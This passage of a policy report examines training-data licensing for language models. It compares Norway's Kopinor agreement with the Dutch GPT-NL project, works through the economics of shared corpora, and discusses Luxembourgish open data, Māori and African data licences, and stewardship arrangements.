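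One of Keller's criticisms is that individual deals pay only large, organised rights holders and miss the many people who cannot negotiate. Norway's extended licensing would address this without a levy. If the Norwegian authorities approve the extension, the agreement will also cover writers outside Kopinor, and rights holders will be able to exclude their works. But it brings in money only from the National Library, not from the foreign companies whose models most Norwegians use.

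Keller's proposed levy would cover training but not republication, so it would not by itself make any corpus open. It could still encourage developers to say more about their sources, since publishers could no longer use a list of newspapers to sue them for training without a licence.

### What an outside auditor can check

The two arrangements leave different gaps for someone who wants to examine a model independently.

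| What an outsider wants to examine | Norway, under the Kopinor agreement | Netherlands, GPT-NL |
|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | Yes, for any model the library shares | Only with access from the project |
| The newspaper articles used in training | No | No, but TNO has promised metadata |
| The other training text | Only what the library chooses to publish | Yes, for the public corpus |
| What an earlier base model learned | Depends on the base model | Not an issue, as GPT-NL had none |
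| The terms for rights holders | Yes, including the fee | Yes, TNO publishes standard terms |

Suppose an assistant repeats a false accusation against a local politician. If it runs on a model the Norwegian library has released, an investigator can download the same version and test how often it repeats the accusation. She might find the accusation in an old newspaper, but she can't search the training corpus to see whether it included the article. If the library built on a company's model, the accusation may have come from that model instead.

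With GPT-NL, she could search the public corpus that van Oort and colleagues released, and she would not have to wonder about a base model. But she would need the project's permission to test the model itself. The public corpus also lacks the text from news publishers. Those 20 billion tokens would add only about 4% to the corpus's roughly 523 billion, but they make up more than a third of the combined Dutch tokens and are the part most likely to name living people and describe recent events.

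The Dutch measures against extraction could also hinder tests for memorisation. To find out whether a model has memorised an article, a tester normally gives it the opening lines and sees whether it continues the text. If software around the model blocks the answer, the tester learns that the block works but not what the model has stored. Someone with access to the weights could probably bypass that software, which is another reason why publishers may prefer a controlled licence.

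Public authorities can do some checking without the text being published. The GPT-NL team has released its assessment of the model's risks to personal data, and Privacy First reports that the Dutch data protection authority has used the project as an example in discussions of what privacy law allows. The Norwegian contract does not provide for an independent auditor, and it is unclear whether the library could let one search the corpus on the library's premises without handing over any text. Among outsiders, Kopinor and the rights holders have the clearest right to information, and they also receive the money.

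Both developers could publish an inventory of the newspaper text without publishing the articles. TNO says it will release metadata about its copyrighted material, but has not specified how detailed it will be. In Norway, the library must give Kopinor information about the dataset's contents so that Kopinor can divide the fee, and the contract does not forbid the library from publishing a similar list. With the title, date and headline of each article, the investigator could check whether the accusation was in the corpus, and anyone building a test from news articles could check whether the model had been trained on them.

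## Should training text be a shared public resource?

The Norwegian and Dutch agreements treat newspaper articles as something to sell. People who build open corpora tend to think of training text more the way governments think of weather data, which the public pays for once and everyone may use. Some Indigenous and African organisations reject both models because they want speakers of a language to decide who uses their text and on what terms.

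### One corpus or five

Baack and colleagues describe open datasets as public goods, which everyone can use without leaving less for others. Economists usually add a second condition, that the supplier can't keep anyone out. Training text meets that condition only after someone publishes it, because the owner of a private corpus can charge for access.

Preparing text, which includes checking its licence, takes the same work whether one developer uses the result or a hundred do. In *Open but Incompatible*, van Gassen (2026) audited more than twenty families of corpora in African languages. WAXAL's documentation contradicted its stated attribution licence. Tanzil carried an attribution label but also banned derivatives, which van Gassen says rules out even annotating the text. When one developer publishes a problem like these, others don't have to find it themselves.

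Suppose five developers want a clean corpus of the same smaller language. The amounts here are invented:

- Preparing the corpus costs €2 million, however many people use it.
- Publishing and maintaining it costs another €0.5 million.
- All five need the same text, and it is worth the same amount to each.

| | Worth €3 million to each | Worth €1 million to each |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer acts alone | All five prepare a corpus. Cost €10 million, net gain €5 million | Nobody prepares one. Net gain zero |
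| They share one corpus | Cost €2.5 million, net gain €12.5 million | Cost €2.5 million, net gain €2.5 million |

In the first column, sharing saves €7.5 million of duplicated work. Most smaller languages are probably closer to the second column, where the corpus is worth twice its cost to the five developers together, but none of them would pay for it alone.

Suppose a corpus costs €2.5 million to build and is worth €1 million to each of five developers. They could split the cost at €0.5 million each, but a developer who lets the other four pay can still download the corpus and get the full €1 million of value. If three of the five free-ride like this, the remaining two would each have to pay €1.25 million for something worth €1 million to them, so the corpus would not get built. A government can prevent this by funding the corpus from taxes.

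A company could also prepare the corpus privately and cover its costs by selling it to all five for €0.6 million each. That price would shut out a student or a municipality, even though an extra copy costs almost nothing to make. Outsiders also could not inspect the text.

The saving depends heavily on the number of developers and how similar their needs are. If n developers each need a corpus that costs C to prepare, a share s of the work is common to all of them, and publishing costs U, then sharing saves (n − 1) × s × C − U. With five developers who have only 40% of the work in common, the saving falls from €7.5 million to €2.7 million. With one developer, sharing saves nothing and adds the cost of publishing. The economic case for sharing Danish text is therefore largely that it avoids duplicated work, while the case for Faroese depends more on whether anyone prepares a corpus at all.

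Some indirect evidence suggests that smaller languages get too little text. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), all African languages together make up less than 0.5% of the more than four billion documents in FineWeb2, while Russian alone makes up 13.3%. But the amount of text on the web also depends on schooling and internet access. A Kenyan project that collected 30,000 sentences each in Kidawida, Kalenjin and Dholuo in a year gives more direct evidence about cost. Many people were keen to contribute, but *Building low-resource African language corpora* (2025) concludes that large datasets still need funding.

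### Luxembourg's public portal

Luxembourg is one state that pays for language data and gives it away. In *Giving Luxembourgish a Voice in the Digital World* (Portail Open Data, November 2026), the linguist Daniel Wagener describes what ZLS, the state's centre for the Luxembourgish language, has released on the government's data portal.

One ZLS dataset contains 150,000 words of Luxembourgish that professionals translated into English, French and German. The originals include dictionary examples, news articles and parliamentary debates, all in the public domain or used with explicit permission. At an assumed 15 cents a word, the translations would cost about €67,500, which is little for a ministry but a lot for a start-up testing an idea. ZLS also published the full word list behind its spellchecker and 60 hours of transcribed speech, with one version of the transcripts that keeps every hesitation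 and another that tidies them up.

These collections are far too small to pretrain a language model. They are more useful for teaching an existing model to translate or transcribe, or for testing whether it can.

ZLS prefers CC0, a Creative Commons waiver of all rights, and offers its data on equal terms to students and multinational companies. Wagener's main reasons are that public money paid for the work and that the market alone is unlikely to produce enough good data for such a small language. ZLS is also too small to build every application itself.

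Some small developers have used the free data. The online dictionary's entry on Portail Open Data, which dates from 2022, lists applications published in 2026 by a small company, an individual and the government's information service, as well as Kawi, which teaches Luxembourgish to children aged three to six. The list shows that free data can help newcomers get started, but not how many people use their products or whether the developers could have built them without it.

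Microsoft also used the dictionary as an open data source for a free Luxembourgish language pack, according to Delano's *Luxembourgish gets Microsoft boost, new publications*. So a large foreign company will sometimes support a small language when someone else has prepared the data. It is harder to tell whether the same data has improved any company's chatbot, since most developers don't disclose their sources. But the Danish experiments described earlier show that training a foreign model on shared text can make it better at predicting Danish.

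### Independence and preservation

Shared text can also make a country less dependent on one supplier. After Anthropic's Fable model abruptly became unavailable in 2026, a debate began in the Netherlands about dependence on American AI, according to Open Future. A corpus could not have replaced Fable, and a downloaded open-weight model would have given more immediate protection. But a ministry can reuse the text whenever it switches to a new supplier's model.

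Preservation is a stronger argument for keeping copies than for open licences. Van Gassen found that 402 of the 405 web addresses behind the Congolese Radio Corpus no longer worked. If several institutions had held copies of the recordings, the loss of a website would have mattered much less. A closed national archive could also keep copies, but an open licence lets people make them before anyone realises the original is at risk.

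### Large firms may gain most

*An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026) argues that equal terms favour whoever has the most computing power, money and skilled staff. A large company can combine free local text with its other data and reach the market first, leaving little room for a local product.

In *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, Okorie and Omino (2025) tell a story in which four African colleagues and their collaborators build a corpus of 20 languages, and their funder releases it under CC0. A global company then uses the corpus to make a translation tool that local schools and the contributors can't afford. Okorie and Omino based such stories on conversations with African developers, so this one is good evidence of what contributors fear, but not of how often it happens.

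Suppose one of the five developers in the worked example is a multinational that takes most of the customers, so the corpus is worth €4 million to it and only €0.1 million to each of the others. The total benefit is €4.4 million, still well above the cost of €2.5 million, but about 90% of it goes to the company that least needed help. A government that mainly wants its language to work on every phone may find that acceptable, but if it wants a local industry, the project has failed.

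This probably explains much of the disagreement between ZLS and the African lawyers. Luxembourg's taxpayers have already paid for the data, and ZLS wants as many products as possible. The contributors in the story gave their time because they expected their communities to benefit.

### Authors and personal data

The economic case for sharing training text covers text that already exists, but not how to pay authors to write new books. Publishing a recent novel in a corpus also gives away the book itself, and a levy on training would not compensate for that loss. Useful text therefore cannot all be treated as a free resource, but these objections are much weaker for laws, council minutes and books whose copyright has expired.

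Even books in the public domain are not always available. Baack and colleagues cite a New York Public Library estimate that about 480,000 books published between 1929 and 1989 are in the public domain in the United States because nobody renewed their copyright, but the titles remain unidentified. Google has scanned many old books but restricts bulk access even to those it considers free of copyright. A government that pays for scanning can avoid such restrictions by insisting on the right to publish the scans.

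Personal data is a harder problem because money cannot solve it. A corpus maintainer can delete a person's words from the next release but can't recall the copies other people have downloaded, or remove what models have already learned. Exposure can also cause material harm. Okorie and Omino point out that farming data may reveal land boundaries, and farmers fear that others could use this information to take their land.

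Controlled access is a partial remedy. Tarkowski notes that Hugging Face lets data holders register requests for access and monitor use. The holder then knows whom to contact when someone asks for a deletion, but still has to trust the recipients to carry it out. Controlled access is usually the better choice for private conversations or identifiable voices, but it would add work for statutes and protect hardly anyone.

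### Whether to fund text or adapt a model

A government could instead spend its money on adapting a strong existing model. The Norwegian experiment clearly supports this over training from scratch, and GPT-NL's weak test scores also support it.

But adaptation also needs text. The Apertus team could prepare its Romansh examples only because Romansh speakers and researchers had already produced suitable material. An adapted model becomes outdated once a better base model appears, but the examples can be used again.

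The benefit of more text also varies between languages. The word games described earlier suggest that more Danish text might make little difference to users of the best closed model, and that shared text could help most where open-weight models are still weak, as in Irish.

No study seems to have compared the results of spending the same sum on text and on adaptation. With a small budget, a ministry should probably pay first for good tests and a modest amount of carefully prepared text, then use both to adapt an existing model. A corpus of billions of tokens makes more sense if several developers are likely to use it.

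### Community authority over data

Many Indigenous organisations first ask who has authority over a text, and they may refuse to share it even if nobody can show a particular harm. Advocates of public training text, by contrast, assume that sharing is good unless it harms someone.

The best-known statement of this position is the CARE principles of collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Participants at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, drafted them in November 2018, according to ELOKA, an Arctic data service. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) explains that they complement the FAIR principles, under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE instead concerns the people the data comes from. The alliance has members in Norway, Sweden and Finland, where most Sámi live.

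The University of Auckland's *CARE principles for Indigenous data* give Indigenous peoples a right to benefit from their data and authority to control it. The principles are not a licence and do not forbid open publication, so a community could use its authority to release everything under CC0. Open release conflicts with the principles when a funder or developer makes that choice for the community.

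This authority belongs to a group, so individual consent does not cover it. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, notes that individual rights offer limited protection when companies can draw conclusions about whole groups. She adds that many Māori regard genealogies as sacred. An elder might agree to publish a recording of her voice, but the family history she recites concerns her relatives too. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports that at a summit in November 2026 the Māori technologist Amber Craig described data as a living treasure to look after rather than own, and said that it should stay in Māori hands.

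### The Kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand, digitised thousands of hours of recordings and used Māori speech to build a transcription tool, Kaituhi. Te Hiku Media's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) attributes the broadcaster's success in gathering speech partly to the trust it had built with Māori communities. A company without those relationships probably could not have collected the same material.

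*Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship. Under the Kaitiakitanga License, Te Hiku Media looks after the data on behalf of the people it came from, and any benefit should go back to them. Te Hiku does not release the data openly. It judges requests by Māori custom and, according to its *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*, gives priority to Indigenous communities and those who support them.

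Te Hiku Media licenses its software under separate versions of the Kaitiakitanga License. Developers must sign a binding agreement to use the programming interface of Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language platform. Kukutai lists surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building Māori corpora among the prohibited uses. Without the ban on building corpora, a company could run recordings through Te Hiku's software and use the transcripts to train a competing model. Under the *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, people who submit data keep guardianship of it and decide whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service.

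These terms are not open licensing in the strict sense, because Te Hiku decides case by case and forbids some purposes. Te Hiku also calls them a "living license" that it will change as needed, so a developer can't be sure what the terms will be in five years.

Te Hiku argues that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open technology, and that if they simply open their data, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally". It also acknowledges that communities that withhold knowledge to protect it may end up keeping it from their own people, which interrupts its transmission. This risk matters for Te Hiku's tribes because 84% of their members live outside the region, so Te Hiku puts much of its material online for them through its own platform.

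The licence has legal limits. Kukutai writes that Indigenous peoples often lack enforceable intellectual property rights in their collective knowledge, and that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty. Te Hiku can enforce signed agreements, but its licence does not stop a company from collecting Māori text elsewhere on the web. Restricted access also makes outside checks harder, which matters for the accountability argument. Te Hiku builds the tools and controls access to the data, so independent scrutiny depends mainly on the tribes' trustees and anyone else Te Hiku gives access.

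### The Nwulite Obodo licence

Okorie and Omino developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence with other researchers in 2024. They wanted a standard document that anyone could attach to an African dataset, with terms that depend on where the user is.

*The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* (Koros and Ogonjo, 2025) sets out a licence under which users in developing countries pay nothing for data. They must credit the source and put any adapted version under the same or a compatible licence. They must also check where a recipient is before sending data to a richer country. Users in high-income countries must first pay a royalty or give the provider another benefit, such as access to computers or a role in the project. Anyone who breaks the terms loses their rights, but regains them by correcting the breach within 30 days.

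The licence's designers call it open because everyone can get access on some terms, but it does not meet Baack and colleagues' definition of "openly licensed". A Kenyan researcher may get the data free, but she can't pass it to a colleague in Denmark on the same terms. A similar, earlier licence is Creative Commons' Developing Nations licence, which grants free use only within developing countries, according to the text reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB.

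Sources disagree about the licence's rules on commercial use. Okorie and Omino say that users in developing countries may sell products based on the data, but only outside those countries, so that communities don't have to buy back what they contributed. Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), which releases a Setswana dataset under the licence, says that commercial users must contact its creators. If Okorie and Omino are right, the licence could stop a Nairobi company from selling a Dholuo app in Kenya, even though it is meant to help local businesses.

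The licence also divides countries oddly. It counts China as developing, along with every other country that the World Bank does not class as high-income, so a Luxembourg university would owe a benefit for using the data while one of China's largest AI companies would not. Lelapa AI, an African research lab, responded with a similar licence that separates Africa from everywhere else.

Tarkowski doubts whether communities can enforce the benefit-sharing, because they would have to find out who has used their data. He adds that the licence cannot make a dataset's provider consult the community. Consultation did happen in the first case, where people who helped to create a speech dataset in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with five million speakers, chose the licence in workshops.

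In April 2026, Tarkowski described it as one licence applied to one dataset, but the Ugandan organisation behind Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026) had already used the licence in January to release over 350 clips of local radio, all in English so far. The Setswana dataset followed in May. The Kenyan project described earlier released its Dholuo recordings under CC0, so Dholuo speech data is now available under both sets of terms. In a few years, researchers could compare which terms led to more products and whether speakers received anything in return.

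New licences also make text harder to combine. van Gassen points out that nobody can publish share-alike and non-commercial Creative Commons text together in one dataset. Mixing Nwulite Obodo text with Wikipedia would probably create a similar problem, since each licence has its own requirements for adapted versions. Being unable to combine datasets is a much bigger problem for a language with three usable ones than for English.

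These drawbacks seem acceptable for recordings and traditional knowledge that people shared because they trusted the collector. They are harder to justify for laws and ministry reports, which the public has already paid for and which contain little that a community would want to keep private.

### Who looks after the text

Whatever the licence, someone has to store the text, answer requests and deal with complaints. The table compares four arrangements.

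| Steward | Who decides | Who pays | Who can withdraw text |
|---|---|---|---|
| National library (Norway's newspaper agreement) | The library, within the law and its contract | The state | Rights holders, from future training |
| Public data portal (Luxembourgish) | The institution that publishes each dataset | The state | The publishing institution, but only from the portal |
| Research consortium (Danish Dynaword) | The maintainers, who also review outside contributions | Mostly research institutions | Rights holders can complain; maintainers remove text from the next release |
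| Community trust (Te Hiku) | The guardians, following Māori custom | The community, with government grants | The community can refuse further access |

National libraries differ in how openly they share text, mostly because they differ in what they have the right to share. Norway's is not allowed to pass its newspapers on, whereas Luxembourg's lets anyone download and freely use the datasets on its own site, as Chronicle.lu reports.

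Libraries and government portals are the most likely to survive for decades, but they may be slow to respond to speakers, and a minority may not trust the state that runs them. A consortium knows what developers need, but its grants end and its experts change jobs. A community trust can gather material that people would refuse to give anyone else, but it may have only a few staff to judge requests and may depend on the government it wants independence from. Te Hiku has relied partly on public funds for its language technology. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) reports that other Māori organisations are building shared infrastructure, including a storage network run by the tribal data body Te Kāhui Raraunga.

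Training data in one language can be shared under several arrangements at once. Norwegian ministries could publish their Northern Sámi documents under an open licence, while a Sámi organisation could hold recordings of elders and decide who may use them. If both listed their holdings in one public catalogue, a developer could download the documents immediately and would know whom to ask about the recordings.
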